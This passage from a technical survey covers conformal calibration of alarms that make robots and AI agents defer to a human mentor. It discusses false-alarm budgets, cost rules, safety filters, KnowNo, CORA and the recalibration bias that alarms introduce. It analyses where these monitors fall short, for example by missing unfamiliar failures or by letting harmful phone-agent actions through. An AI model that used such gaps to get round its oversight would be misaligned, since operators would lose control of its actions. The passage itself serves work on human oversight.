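Bashari and colleagues propose Label-Trim, in which a person inspects the highest-scoring calibration cases and removes only confirmed outliers. The false-alarm rate exceeds α by at most 1/(n₀ + 1) if the number inspected is fixed in advance at no more than α(n + 1) and the remaining outliers tend to score high. With 99 calibration runs and α = 0.05, the operator may inspect up to five.

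Tests of the method used six image data sets and a target false-alarm rate of 1%, with 50 cases inspected each time. The table shows averages over the data sets. The last two columns compare the number of outliers detected with the number detected without cleaning.

| Outliers in the calibration set | False alarms, no cleaning | False alarms, top scores deleted | False alarms, Label-Trim | Detections, Label-Trim | Detections, all outliers removed |
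|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 1.7% | 1.0% | 1.17 times | 1.17 times |
| 3% | 0.5% | 2.7% | 1.0% | 1.52 times | 1.55 times |
| 5% | 0.4% | 3.6% | 0.8% | 1.79 times | 1.96 times |

Label-Trim worked almost as well as removing every outlier, except at the highest contamination level, where some outliers remained after 50 inspections. Inspecting 50 random cases and calibrating only on the normal ones would have been useless at this target, because no p-value could be below 1/51.

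The method depends on reviewers who can recognise outliers. A reviewer who removes clumsy but normal runs raises the false-alarm rate, just as deleting the top scores does. An operator who has a small clean set and a large contaminated one but can't inspect more cases can combine them using the method in *General Synthetic-Powered Inference* (2025). In the paper's tests on tabular data, error rates stayed near the target. When the larger set was of good quality, combining the two also detected more outliers than using the clean set alone.

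## Choosing when an agent asks for help

So far, the parcel robot's alarm has stopped the arm, but it could also trigger deference, in which an agent passes a decision to a human or other mentor instead of acting on its own policy. Because the mentor's time is limited, the operator can choose α based on how much of it is available.

### From the mentor's time to α

Suppose the robot completes 500 normal episodes a week and the mentor has time for 25 needless requests. The operator then sets α = 25/500 = 0.05 per episode. If one answer settles an episode, the operator counts false alarms per episode and sets the threshold using the highest score from each calibration episode.

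The figure of 25 needless requests a week is an average. With 199 calibration episodes, the weekly number has a standard deviation of about 9, compared with 5 if the false-alarm rate were exactly 5%. If the mentor can't handle more than 25 in any week, α has to be lower. At α = 0.03, the chance of more than 25 needless requests in a given week is about 8%.

The mentor also spends time on requests about novel episodes. If 1% of all episodes are novel, there are about five a week alongside the 500 normal ones, and an alarm with 60% power catches three of them. With the 25 false alarms, the mentor gets 28 requests, of which only 11% concern a novel episode. This share depends heavily on how common novel episodes are. With the same α and power, it would be about 1% if one episode in 1,000 were novel and 57% if one in ten were.

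Lowering α would raise the share of requests that concern novel episodes. For that share to reach half, α would have to be about 0.006, which requires at least 166 calibration episodes. This assumes the power stays at 60%, but lowering α usually reduces it.

Novel episodes can go well and normal ones can fail, so the operator can measure the share of justified requests only by recording whether each answer improved the outcome. This share is worth tracking because a mentor who finds nothing wrong in eight of every nine requests may start approving them all without looking.

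### Budgets, FDR targets and costs

A false-alarm budget is only one way to decide when the robot should ask.

| Rule | What the operator sets | What the rule needs | What can still vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-alarm budget | Share of normal episodes that lead to a request | Normal calibration episodes | Share of requests that are needless |
| FDR target | Expected share of requests that concern normal episodes | A batch of p-values or an online procedure | Number of requests |
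| Cost rule | Cost of a request and loss from a failure | Probability of failure in each episode | Number of requests and share that are needless |

An FDR target suits a mentor who doesn't mind many requests as long as most of them concern novel episodes. In a week with 100 novel episodes, the agent could send 100 requests or more. BH suits only a later review of recordings, so live requests would need an online procedure. Online procedures often detect little when outliers are rare.

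The cost rule is to ask when the expected loss avoided exceeds the cost of asking. Let q be the probability that the episode fails if the arm carries on alone, L the loss from a failure, r the share of that loss the mentor would prevent and c the cost of a request. The robot should ask if

$$q\,r\,L>c.$$

If a request costs $2, a failure costs $100, and the mentor would prevent 80% of that loss, the robot should ask whenever the probability of failure, q, is above 2/80, or 2.5%.

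A p-value can't take the place of q, because it describes only how often normal episodes score this high. Suppose the operator calibrates on successful episodes. Let π be the share of episodes that fail, and let f₁ and f₀ be the densities of the p-value among failing and successful episodes. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{q}{1-q}=\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\times\frac{f_1(p)}{f_0(p)}.$$

Conformal calibration makes f₀, the density of p-values among successes, roughly 1, but it does not estimate the failure rate π or the density among failures, f₁. Suppose a p-value near 0.03 is five times as common among failures as among successes. If 1% of episodes fail, the probability of failure given that p-value, q, is about 4.8%, and the robot should ask for help. If 0.1% fail, q is about 0.5% at the same p-value, and the robot should carry on.

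With enough labelled episodes, an operator can estimate q and use it as the score. Budget and cost rules are then closely related. *ALARM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which describes a system that can refer uncertain images and videos to a human expert, cites a proof by Vojtěch Franc and colleagues that the optimal strategy is the same whether each referral has a cost or the share of referrals is limited. In both cases, the classifier ranks cases by a suitable measure of uncertainty, and only the cutoff differs. A novelty score may rank cases quite differently.

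Gao also describes choosing the threshold either by setting a budget for false alarms or by weighing the benefit of detections against the costs of false alarms and monitoring. The activation-monitor audit used a false-alarm budget and didn't measure those costs.

### What a false-alarm budget leaves open

Calibration on normal episodes limits needless requests for help, but it doesn't limit harmful actions that the agent takes without asking. In the example, the robot doesn't ask for help in two of the five novel episodes.

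The same asymmetry applies when an alarm triggers an automatic fallback instead of a request. A latent safety filter replaces a robot's planned action when a learned world model predicts trouble. The world model is a network that predicts how a scene will change after each action, using a compressed, or "latent", description of the scene. Its predictions can be badly wrong in unfamiliar situations. In one simulated example, it predicted that a car would jump to a safe place when the car should have driven into a forbidden area.

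Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, train several predictors and measure how much they disagree. Their filter treats strong disagreement as a danger in itself and steers the robot away from it. They set the cutoff with conformal calibration on trajectories from the same source as the training data, which limits how often the filter counts familiar trajectories as unfamiliar.

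The method uses a high quantile of the values in each trajectory rather than the highest value. With a 95% quantile, a 100-step trajectory could have five steps above the cutoff and still count as familiar. The guarantee therefore doesn't limit the share of familiar trajectories with at least one override.

The filter was tested on a simulated robot arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three, with 1,000 random starting positions.

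| Filter | Failures | Completed safely | Ran out of time | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 58% | 1% | 0% |
| Earlier filter, ignores uncertainty | 30% | 68% | 1% | 7% |
| New filter | 20% | 72% | 8% | 38% |

The new filter halved the failure rate, but it overrode more than a third of the actions. Seo and colleagues state that their guarantee covers only the detection of unfamiliar transitions, and that the filter as a whole is not guaranteed to prevent every failure.

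In *Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles*, Contreras, Shorinwa and Schwager (2024) use a similar alarm in a simulated self-driving car. The car normally relies on an ensemble of neural networks to predict where a pedestrian will walk. When the networks disagree too much, it switches to a controller that allows for any pedestrian movement up to a maximum speed. They report no collisions with pedestrians in any test, including those in which the pedestrian ran straight at the car. The conformal guarantee doesn't imply this result, because the cautious controller takes over only after an alarm, and the calibration limits false alarms, not missed ones.

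### Calibrating on failures

An operator with recorded failures can limit the miss rate directly. The procedure is the usual one, applied to failing episodes and ranked from the bottom:

1. Record N failing episodes in which nobody intervened.
2. For each episode, note the highest score it reached while there was still time to help.
3. Choose a miss rate ε, and let k be ε(N + 1), rounded down.
4. Have the robot ask as soon as a new episode's score reaches the kth-lowest of the recorded values.

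If the next failing episode is exchangeable with the recorded ones, its highest score falls below this threshold with probability at most k/(N + 1), which is at most ε. With 39 recorded failures and ε = 0.1, k is 4, so the robot asks when the score reaches the fourth-lowest value.

With N failures, the smallest miss rate this method can guarantee is 1/(N + 1), so a 5% limit needs 19 failures and a 1% limit needs 99. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) similarly describes warning systems that need as few as 1/ε data points to guarantee a miss rate of ε. The paper applies the method to a driver warning system and to robotic grasping, and reports that it kept to the guaranteed miss rate with few false alarms.

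If five of the parcel robot's episodes fail each week, collecting 19 failures takes about four weeks and collecting 99 takes about 20. The robot has to run all of these episodes without help, which is unacceptable if a failure can injure someone. The operator can produce failures in a simulator instead, but the limit then applies only to simulated failures. The limit also doesn't cover new kinds of failure. If the recorded failures are all dropped parcels, the method can't guarantee that the robot will ask for help when a belt jams.

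Normal episodes are still useful when failures set the threshold, because they can help build a better score. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction (2025)*, the warning system for a simulated quadcopter used 25 unsafe trajectories and varying numbers of safe ones. The miss rate stayed within its limit with or without the safe trajectories, but adding them reduced false alarms. The method uses all 25 unsafe trajectories for both classification and calibration, so the lowest miss rate it can guarantee is 1/26, or 3.8%. A random forest that held back ten for calibration could guarantee no better than 1/11, or 9.1%.

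#### An opaque bottle of rice

A low miss rate can require very many false alarms. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) had a robot arm tilt an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. Before each movement, a world model predicted the probability of a spill, and the arm stopped if that probability was too high. One version of the model used only a camera, while the other also used a touch sensor on the gripper.

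The camera couldn't show whether the bottle was full. Without calibration, the camera-only model predicted a spill probability below 20% for more than half of the movements that caused spills. The researchers then recorded 50 spills and calibrated each model to miss at most 12% of them. The cutoff was a predicted probability of 2% for the camera-only model and 24% for the model with touch.

| Model | Full bottle: spilled | Empty bottle: allowed to pour | Empty bottle: stopped needlessly |
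|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 14% | 18% | 82% |
| Camera and touch | 14% | 60% | 40% |

Each figure comes from 50 trials, so a spill rate of 14% is seven trials, which is compatible with the 12% target. Both models let through the same share of spills, but the camera-only model stopped needlessly twice as often. If each stop were a request to a mentor, even the better model would trigger a request for about two in five empty bottles.

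#### Why one score can't meet any two targets

A single threshold determines both the false-alarm rate and the miss rate. Suppose the parcel robot's threshold has to be at least 8.8 to limit false alarms to 5%, but at most 6.9 to limit missed failures to 10%. Then no threshold meets both targets. If the two limits were swapped, any threshold from 6.9 to 8.8 would meet both.

This trade-off was sharp in Seo and colleagues' experiment with a simulated car. With the calibrated cutoff, their filter correctly recognised 93% of safe states and 95% of unsafe ones. With a higher cutoff, it recognised 98% of safe states but only 43% of unsafe ones.

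A better score or an extra sensor can make it possible to meet both targets, as touch partly did for the bottle. The robot could also use both thresholds. It would carry on below 6.9, ask the mentor above 8.8, and in between run a check that doesn't need the mentor, such as looking at the parcel with a second camera. None of the works described here has tested this proposal. The 10% limit would then apply to failures that get neither a check nor a request, so the overall miss rate would also depend on how many failures the check catches. Any normal episodes that fail the check would add to the mentor's workload.

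### KnowNo: asking when several options remain

A robot can ask for help often enough to keep its overall failure rate below a target, instead of limiting needless requests. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents KnowNo, a planner that does this for robots that follow spoken or written instructions. Suppose someone tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. A language model writes four possible next steps, and the program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The language model then assigns a probability to each option.

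These probabilities may be unreliable, so the researchers calibrate them on scenarios where a person has marked the correct option. They choose a cutoff that the correct option's probability should reach in, say, 75% of new scenarios. The robot keeps every option that reaches the cutoff. If exactly one remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose. If the person always answers correctly, the plan can be wrong only when the correct option's probability falls below the cutoff.

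For tasks with several steps, they calibrated on the lowest probability given to the correct option at any step. This treats each task as one unit, just as the maximum score did for whole episodes. They used 400 scenarios, which took about four hours to label for a multi-step task. They chose the cutoff so that, with 99% confidence, it would meet the target for the calibration set in use.

In one test, a real robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's partly unstated preferences. The target was a 75% success rate.

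| Method, 50 trials | Tasks completed | Steps with a request | Tasks with a request |
|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 74% | 58% | 92% |
| Uncalibrated set of options | 72% | 72% | 100% |
| No help | 38% | 0% | 0% |

KnowNo came close to its target, but the robot asked for help in nearly every task. Its guarantee doesn't limit the number of requests, so a mentor with time for 25 a week couldn't rely on it to keep requests within that number.

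A weaker language model leads to more requests for help. In a kitchen test with a target of 85%, the original model, PaLM-2L, produced correct plans in 87% of trials, with requests in 67%. GPT-3.5 also produced correct plans in 87% of trials, but with requests in 86%. Both models are more than three years old, so these request rates are a poor guide to those of current models.

In the kitchen test, 87% of the plans were correct but only 76% of tasks succeeded, because the robot couldn't always carry out a correct plan. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee assumes successful execution, a complete description of the scene and faithful human help. If the person sometimes chose the wrong option, the failure rate would rise.

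### CORA: a budget for harmful actions

*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to agents that operate a phone by tapping, typing and swiping. A network called the Guardian estimates the risk of each proposed action. If the risk is at or below a threshold, the agent acts. Otherwise, a second network decides whether to ask the user for confirmation, abandon the action or make the agent reconsider it.

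Calibration requires n steps with labels for which actions were harmful. CORA uses the largest threshold τ for which

$$\frac{1+\#\{i\le n:\text{step } i \text{ is harmful and its risk score is at most }\tau\}}{n+1}\le\alpha.$$

If the steps are exchangeable, the probability that the next step is both harmful and executed is at most α. The miss rate, which is the share of harmful actions that are executed, can be much higher than α. If 4% of proposed actions are harmful, an agent that executes everything satisfies the bound for α = 0.05 but misses every harmful action. To limit the miss rate to 10% in this case, the operator would need α = 0.1 × 0.04 = 0.004, and therefore at least 249 labelled steps.

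It also does not limit the share of executed actions that are harmful, although Feng and colleagues say it does. If an agent executes half of its proposed actions and 5% of all steps are both harmful and executed, then 10% of its executed actions are harmful.

The guarantee applies to a single step, but a phone task has many. If the limit on harmful actions is 1% per step, up to 30% of 30-step tasks could include one. Steps within a task also depend on one another. The researchers split their data into blocks to reduce this dependence, but that doesn't make the steps exchangeable.

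On 1,075 held-out steps with a 5% budget, CORA executed 90% of the actions and referred the other 10%. Harmful executed actions made up 2.4% of all steps, well within the budget. In a separate comparison with the same threshold, however, the figure was 5.7%. Exceeding the budget by 0.7 percentage points could be due to chance, but the difference between 2.4% and 5.7% is harder to explain.

Two other tests show what the budget doesn't control. On MobileRisk, a public benchmark for phone agents, CORA detected 76% of risky cases but also flagged 54% of safe ones. On the researchers' own set of 150 deliberately harmful tasks, CORA executed 80% of steps, while AutoGLM, the agent it was built around, executed 44% on its own. Steps that were both harmful and executed made up 4.4% of all steps with CORA and 3.6% with AutoGLM. CORA's main gain in this test was therefore letting the agent do more,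 rather than reducing harm.

| Method | Labels needed for calibration | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm calibrated on normal episodes | Normal episodes | Share of normal episodes with a request |
| Alarm calibrated on failures | Failing episodes | Share of failures without a request |
| KnowNo | Correct option at each step | Share of tasks with a wrong plan |
| CORA | Harmful and harmless steps | Share of all steps that are harmful and executed |

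### Agents that learn from a mentor

The detectors above don't change after calibration, so a robot that asks for help in 5% of normal episodes this week will do the same next year. Separate theoretical work covers agents that learn from a mentor's answers and need less help over time.

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent that considers many possible models of the world and judges each plan by its worst expected result under the models that still seem plausible. Roughly, the agent defers to a mentor when a randomly drawn estimate of what the mentor would achieve is far enough above the agent's own worst-case forecast. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least about as well as the mentor, while its probability of deferring falls to zero. They also prove that a designer can make the probability of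 the agent ever causing an unprecedented event as small as they like by making the agent pessimistic enough.

These results assume that the true world is among the models the agent considers, that the set of models meets further conditions, and that the agent has far more computing power than any real agent has. They show that such an agent is possible in principle, but don't give the parcel robot's operator a program to run.

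In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) consider an agent that faces a long series of decisions, any of which could cause an irreversible catastrophe. They prove that, without further assumptions, the agent must either keep asking a mentor for help at a constant rate or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an agent could learn in the usual setting, where no mistake is catastrophic, and if what the mentor does in one situation is nearly as safe in similar ones, their algorithm's chance of avoiding catastrophe approaches the mentor's, and the share of decisions that require help approaches zero.

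The algorithm asks for help at random from time to time. It also asks whenever the current situation is too far from those in which the mentor has recommended the action the algorithm plans to take. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut et al., 2025) extends the approach to agents whose actions affect the situations they face next. The number of requests again grows more slowly than the number of decisions.

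These theorems describe long-run behaviour and don't limit the number of requests per week, so early on the agent may ask far more often than a mentor can answer. A conformal alarm has a known rate of needless requests from the start, but it doesn't limit catastrophes. None of the works discussed here combines the two approaches. KnowNo comes closest among the conformal methods, because it uses a human helper and limits failures, but it doesn't learn from the helper's answers.

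An agent like Plaut and colleagues' could use a conformal p-value to test whether a situation is unfamiliar. This is untested, and their safety proof would not hold as it stands. Their agent asks for help whenever it has no sufficiently similar example, however many requests this takes, while an alarm with a fixed α would miss some unfamiliar situations. The detector would also change as the agent learned, so the operator would have to recalibrate it repeatedly.

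### How requests distort the next calibration set

Recalibration is risky when the alarm affects which episodes the operator keeps. If the operator drops the normal episodes in which a 5% alarm made the mentor take over, then recalibrates at 5% on the rest, the false-alarm rate rises to 9.75%, as calculated earlier. The mentor gets about 49 needless requests a week instead of 25.

The error grows if the operator repeats the process. With large samples, the false-alarm rate after j recalibrations is

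$$1-(1-\alpha)^{j+1}.$$

The false-alarm rate is 14.3% after two recalibrations and 43% after ten, even though the robot hasn't changed. Mixing in older data slows this increase but doesn't stop it. If half of the data for the first recalibration comes from the original, complete calibration set, the rate rises to 7.4% instead of 9.75%.

KnowNo, CORA and the latent safety filters use calibration data collected in advance, so their published tests don't show how large this effect is in practice. The remedies below are therefore proposals.

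The simplest option is to keep the flagged episodes that the mentor confirms as normal. Their final maximum scores are unknown because the mentor took over, but the operator knows that each one is above the old threshold. The operator can therefore set a new threshold at or below the old one. If the correct threshold is now higher, the operator can't tell from these episodes how much higher. It can also be hard to tell whether an interrupted episode would have ended normally.

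Random review avoids both problems. Before each episode, the operator randomly decides whether to run it without the alarm. In the selected episodes, the detector still records scores but sends no requests for help. The mentor watches without seeing the scores and steps in only if danger is visible. The episodes that end normally without intervention form a calibration set that the alarm hasn't distorted. The others can count towards the failures needed for a miss-rate limit, although some might have ended well without the mentor.

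This takes a lot of the mentor's time. If the operator selects 10% of episodes, the mentor watches about 50 a week, twice the budget for needless requests, and collecting 199 normal ones takes about four weeks. If the operator selects 2%, the mentor watches only ten a week, but collecting the same number of normal episodes takes 20 weeks. If running without the alarm is too dangerous, the operator can use the lottery only for low-risk parcels, but the resulting threshold is valid only for those parcels.

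The mentor can also review recordings of quiet episodes, in which the robot didn't ask for help. This is the only way to find failures that nobody noticed at the time, but a small random sample gives little information about rare ones. Suppose the mentor reviews 20 of the 477 quiet episodes each week and finds no failures in three weeks. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate among quiet episodes is still 4.9%, or about 23 unnoticed failures a week.

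The operator can learn more from the same amount of reviewing by giving suspicious episodes a higher chance of review. For example, the mentor might review half of the quiet episodes with scores just below the threshold and 2% of the others. To estimate the total number of missed failures, the operator counts each failure found in the first group as two and each failure in the second as 50. This works well if most missed failures have scores near the threshold. If most of them look ordinary, the estimate depends on a few episodes that each count 50 times, so it will vary widely from week to week.
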